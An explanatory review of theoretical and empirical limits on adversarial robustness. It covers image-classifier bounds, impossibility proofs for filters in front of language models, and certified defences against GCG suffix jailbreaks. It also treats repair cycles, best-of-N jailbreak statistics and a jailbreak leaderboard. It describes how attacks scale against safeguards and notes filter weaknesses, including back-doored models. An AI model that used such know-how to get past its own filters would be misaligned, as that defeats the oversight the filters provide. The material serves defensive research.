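*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives an exact formula for the lowest error rate that any classifier can have under attack when two classes are equally common. If an attacker can change each picture by up to β, and a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are no more than 2β apart, the attacker can turn both into the same picture halfway between them. A classifier can then get only one of the two right. When as many cats and horses as possible are paired in this way, using each picture at most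 once, the lowest possible error rate is half the share of pictures that have a partner. With 2,000 pictures of each animal and 400 such pairs, any classifier must get at least 400 of the 4,000 pictures wrong, or 10%.

Finding the largest number of pairs is an optimal-transport problem, in which the goal is to find the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. The theorem requires almost no assumptions about the data, but researchers can apply it only to the pictures they have. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) notes that the lowest possible error may be zero on a finite sample when the true figure is higher, because the sample omits the pictures in between. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to many classes and to other measures of error, including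 the one developers usually minimise in training.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the limit for pairs of classes in three image sets and compared it with the performance of networks trained on attacked pictures. The networks did worse than the limit, and the gap widened as the permitted change grew. On CIFAR-10, training failed once the attacker could change a picture by 1.5, although reducing the best possible classifier to guessing would take a much larger change.

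Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive a limit from ambiguous pictures. A blurred animal could be a cat or a dog, so even the best classifier gets some such pictures wrong. This unavoidable error rate is called the Bayes error. Robustness requires each picture to have the same label as all the pictures close to it, which makes the classes overlap more and can only raise the Bayes error. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy, compared with the 62.84% that the best method had reached by 2023.

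This ceiling is not firm, so certified training may not be as close to its limit as this suggests. The ceiling falls as the permitted change grows, so one calculated for a given size of change doesn't apply to certificates for smaller changes. Zhang and Sun also had to estimate how CIFAR-10 pictures are distributed in 3,072 dimensions, which is difficult with only tens of thousands of examples. Their definition of robustness is also unusually strict, because a picture with even a 1% chance of belonging to another class counts as a complete failure. They concede that certified accuracy, as normally measured, can exceed the ceiling.

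Bhagoji and colleagues' analysis of Gaussian data shows how robustness can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose two classes differ in one strong feature, which averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, and in 900 weak features, which average +0.1 and −0.1. Each feature has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate classifier on ordinary inputs uses all 901 features and misclassifies 0.02% of them. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 can reverse the signs of all the weak features' averages, and that classifier then misclassifies 93% of inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong feature misclassifies 3.6% of inputs under the same attack, but 2.3% of ordinary inputs.

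Something similar seems to happen with photographs. In one test by Fawzi and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked pictures got 16.0% of ordinary pictures wrong, while the same design with ordinary training got 3.9% wrong. But in the Gaussian case, the trade-off disappears if the attacker's distance measure matches the shape of the data's spread, because the same classifier is then best against every size of attack.

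### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a limit that a developer can overcome by building a larger model. It concerns the model's Lipschitz constant, L. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d input values, more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, L must then be at least

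√(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit the examples somehow, but keeping L small requires about nd.

To see why, suppose the labels are random, each +1 or −1. If the data concentrate as Gaussian data do, a function with a small L has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it can't match both kinds of label, and its chance of fitting all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family of models with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least nd/L².

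CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The minimum L for a network with a hundredth of that many parameters is ten times as high as for a network with nd parameters. By the formula for Lipschitz certificates, the same lead would then support only a tenth of the certified radius.

Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust models of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call the estimate highly speculative, mainly because it replaces the number of pixels with a guess at how many dimensions the images vary in. The largest network by Hu and colleagues is still below that range, but doubling its size helped so little that size is probably not the only obstacle to robustness.

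The theorem assumes noisy labels, parameters of limited size and data that satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any slowly changing function is nearly constant on the data. A developer can avoid the limit by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise. The theorem also doesn't show that a large model will be robust. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites work on a simple kind of network that remains fragile at any size.

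Two results from 2026 extend the theory. Peter reports that Shmalo proved an earlier version of the law, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with weights of any size. Peter's theorem replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows more extreme inputs. The original limit on L still holds if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is no more than about 61 times the number of training examples. Above that threshold, a smooth fit may need only about n√d parameters instead of about nd, which for CIFAR-10 means 2.8 million instead of 154 million.

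*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry condition, and the lower bound on L falls to about √(n/p), which does not depend on dimension. Most of the predicted increase in parameters needed for robustness therefore depends on how strongly real images concentrate.

### How well the theorems fit real images

Comparing the theoretical limits with trained networks gives some idea of how much of today's vulnerability the geometry explains.

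| Data and measure | Limit for any classifier | Networks tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: average distance to an error, at about 1% error | at least 6.59 | 1.3 | Gilmer and colleagues |
| House numbers: change that affects a quarter of pictures, relative to picture length | 36% | 1.4% | Fawzi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10: same measure | 10% | 0.02% with ordinary training, 0.2% when trained on attacks | Fawzi and colleagues |
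| CIFAR-10: certified accuracy | 67.5% | 62.8% | Zhang and Sun |

For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the pictures but is on average 6.59 away from a picture. It lies beyond a flat boundary, in the direction in which the digits vary most. A classifier that made all its errors there would be about five times as robust as the network they trained. They also found a region that contains only 0.01% of the pictures but is on average 0.084 away, in a direction in which the digits hardly vary. The location of the errors therefore matters at least as much as their number, and the digits concentrate far less uniformly than the spheres.

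The limits for house numbers and CIFAR-10 assume that an image generator with 100 random inputs is a good model of real pictures. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that these limits are too generous, because their estimate of the generator's smoothness is cautious. Networks have also improved since 2018. Hu and colleagues can certify most CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.28, about 1% of the length of a plain mid-grey picture, but this is still well below 10%. On this evidence, geometry explains only a small part of current networks' vulnerability, and better training could remove much of the rest.

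Human vision is another test of the theorems, because they apply to any way of labelling pictures. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) therefore applies such bounds to people. Yet people easily resist changes like the one that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many random inputs. The argument has a gap, because the theorems limit the length of a change, not its visibility. A change of length 2.33 could be invisible when spread over a whole picture or obvious when confined to a few pixels, and the theorems don't determine which kind an attacker would need.

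A limit for one distance measure may also be useless for another. In the Gaussian example, the classifier can put all its errors where the first coordinate is below −2.33. An attacker who can change every coordinate by a small amount must then move that one by 2.33 standard deviations to cause errors on half the inputs, which is a large change for a single value. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is similarly weak for attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount. Bhagoji and colleagues found the classes too far apart by that measure for their own limit to be of much interest. None of these results establishes how well a classifier could resist rotated objects or stickers.

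Bastounis and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, and argue that rules without numerical limits must take the inevitability results into account. Regulators could avoid requiring the impossible by specifying which input changes a system must withstand and a maximum failure rate, provided they checked these requirements against the theoretical limits for the data in question.

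## Filters placed in front of a language model

The limits for image classifiers concern small changes to an input, but someone typing to a language model can write anything. Many developers therefore put a filter in front of the model, a separate program that reads each prompt and passes it on, rewrites it or blocks it. A filter is usually cheaper to build and update than the model, and it works even if the filter's owner cannot inspect the model's internals. Since 2025, researchers have published several proofs that no such filter can be perfect, but many working filters do not meet the proofs' assumptions.

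### Filters that rewrite prompts

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. They give each prompt x a score f(x) for how harmful the model's response would be, and call the prompt safe if its score is below a threshold τ and unsafe if it is above τ. The filter D rewrites x as D(x). Ideally, D would be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged so that honest users lose nothing, and pass the model only prompts that score below τ.

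Bhatt and colleagues prove that no rewriter can do all of this if the score is continuous, some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece. They checked the proof by computer.

Suppose that prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, that each number is its own score, and that the threshold τ is 0.5. The rewriter must leave 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on unchanged. These numbers approach 0.5, so the rewriter, being continuous, must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the rewriter fails there.

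The general proof has the same steps. Because the score is continuous, prompts close enough to a safe prompt are also safe. If every limit of safe prompts were also safe, the safe prompts would form a separate piece of the space, which contradicts connectedness. So some prompt z outside the safe region has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The score of z is exactly τ, because it is a limit of scores below τ but is not itself below τ. The rewriter leaves the safe prompts near z unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves z unchanged.

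This guaranteed failure may not matter. In the example, a rewriter could leave every number up to 0.5 unchanged and turn every larger number into 0.5. It would be continuous, and its outputs would never exceed the threshold. It fails only because the definition requires scores strictly below 0.5, and some of its outputs are exactly 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that if the developer sets the threshold where responses are still harmless, the theorem holds but the failure it guarantees does no harm.

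A further theorem concerns prompts that stay clearly unsafe. Suppose the rewriter never increases the distance between two prompts by more than a factor of K, and the score changes by at most ℓ for each unit of distance that the rewriter moves a prompt. Since the rewriter leaves z in place, it can move a prompt at distance r from z by at most (K + 1)r, which lowers the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)r. Any prompt with a score above

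τ + ℓ(K + 1)r

therefore remains unsafe. Such prompts exist only if the score rises much faster in some direction than it falls along the rewriter's own route. If the rewriter moves prompts in the direction in which the score falls fastest, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any stay unsafe.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. They placed prompts on a grid according to how indirect the request was and how heavily it appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated rewriters that move prompts across the grid. One moved prompts almost sideways, at 89.5 degrees to the direction of steepest descent, and left most cells unsafe, including all three that the theorem had predicted would stay unsafe. They also tried discontinuous rewriters. One that could move a prompt by up to five cells left three cells unsafe, and one that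 could move it by up to eight left no unsafe cells on this grid.

Real prompts are discrete strings of characters, so it isn't obvious what continuity should mean for them. Bhatt and colleagues have a separate result for finite sets of prompts. If a rewriter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe, it must turn two different prompts into the same one, because it turns any unsafe prompt into a safe prompt that it would also have left unchanged. Merging prompts loses information, so a program that looks for attacks has to examine the original prompts, but it doesn't let anything harmful through. A rewriter could meet all the requirements by replacing every unsafe prompt with the same harmless sentence.

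Bhatt and colleagues list many defences that their theorems don't cover:

- blocklists and other discontinuous classifiers
- systems that may reject or redirect a prompt
- filters on the model's output
- combinations of several defences
- thresholds that adapt
- human review
- safety training and changes to the model's design

The trilemma therefore does not cover a classifier that flags a prompt and refuses to pass it on, although the paper's introduction gives such classifiers as an example of the defences the trilemma is meant to cover.

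### Filters that are faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that block prompts. The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers proposed in 1996 as a way to send messages to the future. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a set amount of computing time, and using many processors at once doesn't help. Nobody has proved that they exist, but there are several candidates, and cryptographers routinely rely on assumptions of this kind.

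The theorem applies to any source that can produce many different innocent prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for each such source there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish those prompts from the innocent ones. Such a filter blocks nearly the same share of both, so it can't stop the attacks without also blocking most innocent prompts. The filter, unlike the model, doesn't have enough time to solve a puzzle, and training it on more examples would not change that.

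The theorem shows that a model with this weakness exists, not that every model has it. Ball and colleagues build the model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016 a thief stole more than 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason to search for practical versions of the attack, but it does not show how often today's filters fail.

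Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their main theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because it doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would need about as much computation as the model and would itself have to be trustworthy. These are real drawbacks, but an owner could accept them where the stakes are high enough, for example by using a slow filter only for prompts on dangerous subjects. A developer can also look inside the model while it runs, which the filter in the theorem cannot do.

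Two further theorems cover slower filters, including any that runs in polynomial time. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, while in the other the attacker uses the model's public key. Both require a model that cooperates with its attackers, so they matter mainly to someone who suspects that the developer built a back door into the model.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check the model's output. For any model, they construct a second one whose outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first one's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Yet some of the second model's outputs are harmful according to a hypothetical judge, which represents what would eventually happen in the world and which neither the model nor the filter can consult. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain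 clients. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise in the text itself. The theorem therefore has little bearing on filters that look for something recognisable, such as instructions for making a weapon.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a similar limit in practice. They put several kinds of filter around a range of current models and increased the number of queries each filter could make. For every model and filter, the measured rate of harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence of a real lower limit, because they identified harmful output mainly by keywords. A refusal that names the dangerous subject could count as harmful, and no amount of filtering would remove that error.

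### Fixed sets of rules

Vassilev argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, however much computing time the guardrails have. He uses "guardrails" to mean all the rules and checks that decide what a system accepts. His argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that any fixed and consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

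Vassilev applies Gregory Chaitin's later version of Gödel's theorem to the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy forbids. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

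Suppose a checker could prove that no program of up to a million bits can output a particular forbidden prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a prompt with such a proof, and outputs that prompt. This program would need 20 bits for the number one million and perhaps 10,000 for fixed code, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. This contradicts the proof, so the checker can never prove such a statement.

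This doesn't show that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, as Vassilev infers. The checker cannot prove a fact about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but a filter can recognise a request for a bomb recipe without knowing that length. The program in the proof also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, so it needs a reliable way to identify them, which is what a perfect filter would provide. Some policies do have perfect filters. If a policy forbids every prompt that contains a certain word, one line of code can block exactly those prompts.

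*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a sounder version of the argument for filters on a model's output. Suppose the model can produce any finite text. A program can then block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine whether any given text breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but bans on false statements of arithmetic or on programs that would do some specified thing when run are not. For an undecidable policy, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

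A filter can make infinitely many errors and still err extremely rarely. It could misjudge one text of 1,000 characters, one of 1,001 characters and so on forever, without anyone ever encountering one of those texts. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. The theorem also doesn't apply if outputs have a maximum length, because a finite table could then list the right verdict for every text. No computer could store such a table, but that is a practical obstacle and doesn't make the problem undecidable. The same objection applies to Vassilev's version of his theorem for prompts of limited length. It doesn't apply to Ball and colleagues' theorem, because that theorem concerns what a filter can compute in a limited time.

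The incompleteness argument therefore shows very little about practical risk. Vassilev's examples of ambiguous language show more. He notes that "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history, a question about academic cryptography or a request for help with an attack. A filter that has only this sentence can't determine which. The owner has to decide whether to refuse some honest users or help some criminals, and the better choice depends on what the model's answer would enable someone to do.

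Amer and colleagues recommend writing such a policy as a tolerated error rate for a stated use and adversary. They also warn that an unnecessary refusal can do harm, since the blocked answer may have contained a warning or a remedy. Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method of attack, and he advises developers to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their guardrails.

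### Certificates for prompts

Some filters come with guarantees, but only against narrow kinds of attack. Researchers developed the first of these filters in 2023 in response to GCG, an automated attack. GCG searches for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called erase-and-check. It uses an ordinary filter that classifies text as harmful or safe. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token (a word or part of a word), then without its last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. If the filter classifies any of these versions as harmful, the method blocks the prompt. If an attacker has added 20 tokens or fewer to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions is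 the original request, so the method blocks the attack whenever the filter would have caught the request on its own.

The certified detection rate of erase-and-check equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, so researchers can measure it without running an attack. When Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it caught 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, caught all 120 that they tested. Without erase-and-check, a GCG attack that added only 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

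The method must check many more versions of a prompt to cover more general attacks. The table gives the number of versions for a 100-token prompt, and the share of safe prompts that the method let through with DistilBERT as the filter.

| Additions covered | Versions to check | Safe prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 98% |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | about 1,800 | 98.3% |
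| Up to 6 tokens scattered anywhere | about 1.3 billion | 99.2% |

In the tests with scattered tokens, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 28 seconds for six. More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block about 2% of safe prompts, while 1,800 checks would block 83%. DistilBERT avoided this because its training included shortened versions of safe prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy and speed deteriorated badly when Kumar and colleagues used blocks longer than 12 tokens.

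The guarantee assumes that the attacker starts with a request the filter would recognise and only adds to it. It doesn't cover someone who rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages. The filter detected all 120 requests, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%, and the requests came from the same collection as the training examples.

SmoothLLM applies randomized smoothing to prompts. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that the strings GCG produces are fragile. With some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a string's characters brought the attack's success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks which responses are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority. The defence needs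 no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation for each prompt and makes the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks.

The certificate for SmoothLLM assumes that an attack always fails once k characters of the string an attacker adds have changed. Suppose the attacker added 100 of a prompt's 240 characters, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random in each copy. On average, 10 of those changes fall within the attacker's string. If k is 8, each copy has about an 86% chance of being harmless, and the chance that at least half of ten copies are harmless is about 99.9%.

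That assumption rarely holds, according to Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. When they changed more and more characters in attacks on Llama 2, the success rate fell steadily but never reached zero. In one set of tests it was close to

0.292 × exp(−0.376k) + 0.013

after k changes, which is about 4% for six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They replace the original assumption with a weaker one, that an attack fails with at least a stated probability, such as 95%, once k characters have changed. This is more realistic, but the figure comes from measuring known attacks, so the result is closer to a measured success rate than to a proof. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only models with seven billion parameters, and they assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

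Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify Llama 3 against changes to a limited number of tokens. They train the model to handle prompts with missing tokens, and report that the success rate of GCG-style attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2% while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes another smoothing method that works without access to the model's internals.

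### Finding and repairing attacks one by one

The impossibility proofs concern a fixed filter, but developers update theirs when someone finds a new attack. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines when repeated repair is enough. The model assumes a fixed set of N possible attacks and a defender who tests the system in rounds. In each round, the defender has a chance of at least e of finding any given attack that still works, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Before the next round, the defender repairs the system against every attack found, and later updates never undo a repair.

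Any one attack survives a round with a probability of at most 1 − e, so it survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − e)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

N(1 − e)^t

Adding the probabilities gives an upper limit whether or not the attacks are independent. Running ln(N/δ)/e rounds is enough to bring that limit down to δ.

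With a million attacks, an e of 0.001 and 99% confidence, this comes to about 18,400 rounds. The defender would need 13 days at one minute per round, or 50 years at one day per round. The size of the set has little effect. A billion attacks would need about 25,300 rounds, whereas halving e would double the number of rounds.

Even a small e is hard to achieve. If a million attacks work and the defender has at least a 0.1% chance of finding each one, the first round must uncover at least 1,000 of them on average. The condition also applies to the hardest attack in the set. If the testers cannot find certain attacks, e is zero for those attacks, and the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

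Repairs that stop a whole family of attacks make the condition easier to meet. Suppose testers try one of the million attacks at random in each round. If each repair stops only the attack they tried, they need about 14.4 million rounds on average to find every attack. If the attacks belong to 1,000 families of equal size and each repair stops a whole family, they need about 7,500. If only half of all repairs succeed, the time limit roughly doubles, provided the failed ones do no damage.

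Repairs do not always last. Majumdar and Chavan cite work showing that further training can disrupt a model's earlier safety training. They suggest testing every update against all the attacks confirmed so far and a set of harmless prompts that the filter must let through.

Testing also has to continue at a high enough rate. If the chance of finding a particular attack is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the defender is certain to find it eventually. If the chances fall faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the defender has only a 50% chance of ever finding it. Reports of real incidents can also count as discoveries, but they arrive after the damage is done.

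Majumdar and Chavan present their theorem as a way around Vassilev's result, and the two results are consistent. For example, a defender facing an infinite numbered list of attacks could block the first on day one, the second on day two, and so on. The defence would be incomplete every day, yet each attack on the list would eventually stop working.

The same example shows that a defender can eventually repair every attack and still not be safe. The set of possible attacks grows whenever a developer lets a model read longer prompts or gives it new tools. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender will still eventually repair every attack, as long as each one has some fixed chance of discovery in every round after it becomes possible. But new attacks keep appearing in the meantime. If ten appear in each round and the defender has a 0.1% chance per round of finding each, an attack works for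 1,000 rounds on average. After a few thousand rounds, the number of working attacks levels off at about 10,000.

An attacker needs only one of those 10,000. The defender can reduce the number by finding attacks faster, blocking whole families of attacks at once or adding new capabilities more slowly. Halving the average time to discovery would still leave about 5,000, so the remaining risk depends on how hard it is to find one and how much damage it would do.

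## Measuring how often, and at what price, attacks succeed

No proof covers everything a person might type to a language model, so developers have to estimate its vulnerability from tests. These tests usually measure either how often attacks succeed or the resources needed to find one that works reliably.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose testers make n independent attempts to break a model, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e^−3 is about 0.05. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/n, which is 0.3% after 1,000 failed attempts.

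A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%. At 0.3% per attempt, it is 95%. So even if 1,000 test attacks all fail, testers can't rule out that an attacker who makes 1,000 similar attempts will almost certainly succeed. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is at most 1%, testers would need about 300,000 failures in a row.

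The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble future attacks. A thousand slight variations on one prompt tend to fail together, so they may provide only as much evidence as a few independent tests. An expert who learns from each refusal may do much better on the thousandth attempt than on the first.

### When some requests are easier than others

The 63% figure depends on every attempt having the same chance of success, but models usually refuse requests on some subjects more reliably than on others. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed. If every harmful request has a 10% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries each one ten times will get answers to 65% of them. If instead one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, the share stays at 10% however often the attacker tries.

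Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, present a method called SABER for predicting how the share of broken requests grows with the number of attempts. A request counts as broken once at least one attempt has produced a harmful answer. SABER assumes that the success chances of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts each is then about

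C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β.

An attacker with N attempts usually succeeds on requests whose chance of success per attempt is well above 1/N, and usually fails on those well below it. In a Beta distribution, the share of requests with a chance below a small value x is proportional to x^α. Setting x = 1/N gives the N^(−α) in the formula. A small α means many requests have a chance very close to zero, so extra attempts raise the attacker's success rate only slowly.

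In one of their simulations, Feng and colleagues draw each request's success chance per attempt from a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which has an average of 9%. After 100 attempts per request, about 26% of requests remain unbroken, compared with 0.007% if every request had the average chance.

If testers have already measured the success rate after n attempts, they can predict it for N attempts without knowing C:

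success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose that after 100 attempts on each request, attacks have broken 60% of requests and 40% remain unbroken. If α is 0.4, going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40, which reduces it to 16% and raises the success rate to 84%. If α is 0.1, 32% remain unbroken and the success rate is 68%. Halving the unbroken share takes nearly six times as many attempts when α is 0.4 and about 1,000 times as many when it is 0.1.

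To estimate α, testers make a moderate number of attempts at each request, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. In the simulation, which used 159 requests, 50 attempts at each gave almost as good an estimate as 1,000. On real attacks, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.)

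How quickly an attack's success rate grows with repeated attempts can matter more than its success rate on the first. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, one kind of attack did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts would have misled a developer facing automated attacks. The fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a developer can't reuse it for a new model.

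A single Beta curve can fit badly. Every such curve eventually reaches 100%, but if a filter always blocks the same 30% of requests, the true success rate never exceeds 70%. The curve can also underestimate success. If a group of requests each have a chance of about one in 1,000 per attempt, few succeed within 100 attempts but nearly all succeed within 10,000. Testing each request 100 times can't distinguish these two cases well, because a request with a one in 1,000 chance fails all 100 attempts about 90% of the time. The forecast therefore depends most on requests with very low chances of success, which these tests measure poorly. Starting from a measured success rate, as the formula above does, corrects some of this error, and Feng and colleagues found that this version usually worked best.

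The judge, the program that decides whether an answer is harmful, also makes errors, and these accumulate over repeated attempts. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, then after 1,000 attempts at each request it will have recorded at least one false success on about 63% of the requests that the model refused every time. People should therefore check a sample of the recorded successes before anyone relies on a success rate measured over very many attempts.

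### Who gains more from extra computation

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured whether an attacker's spending on more attempts has more effect than a developer's spending on more training. It tested two families of open models, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. The defence was adversarial training, which means repeatedly attacking the model and training it on the attacks.

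Increasing a model's size did not, on its own, reliably protect it from attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth of its size.

With adversarial training, the attacker had the advantage at every model size studied. When the defender increased computation, the attacker could maintain the same success rate by increasing computation by a smaller factor. For example, if the attack computation needed grew with the square root of the defence computation, a developer who used 100 times as much computation for training would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually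 gain the advantage if that trend continues.

Their comparison is of how fast each side's effort grows, not of total effort. The developer trains a model once, but the attacker in this study had to search again for every input. A universal jailbreak removes that difference, because the attacker searches once and reuses the result.

Later evidence is more favourable to defenders, though it mostly concerns products with several layers of safeguards rather than adversarial training alone. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, although testers still broke every system. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so the improvement seems to have come from work on safeguards rather than from more capable models.

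Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI and co-wrote the scaling study, argued for most of a decade that attackers had the advantage. In The Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he says that defenders now appear to have it when someone wants detailed help with a harmful project over a long conversation. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating coherently through thousands of words without any monitor noticing, whereas fooling an image classifier takes only one wrong label. Gleave is less hopeful about dual-use requests, which have both harmful and legitimate uses.

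### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI published a comparison of four companies' leading models on 29 July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, most of which took place in the week of 13 July. The tests covered five threat domains: chemical, biological, explosive, cyber, and radiological and nuclear combined.

Each domain had 72 harmful requests. Half stated a harmful aim openly, and half asked for technical details with few legitimate uses. Outside experts reviewed the technical requests. Timm and colleagues call an attack a universal jailbreak if it gets usable help with at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain. They chose a high threshold partly so that a few ambiguous requests would not affect the result.

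They tested 1,500 attacks, assembled from 67 components mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined components at random to make 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. More than 100 million combinations were possible, so this was a small sample. All the attacks were static, meaning the testers fixed them in advance and did not adapt them to a model's replies.

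Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the test had three stages:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to continue or qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 8 | 4 |
| Retest | 24 new ones | 12 |
| Full set | 72 | 54 |

The screening stage rejects few effective attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

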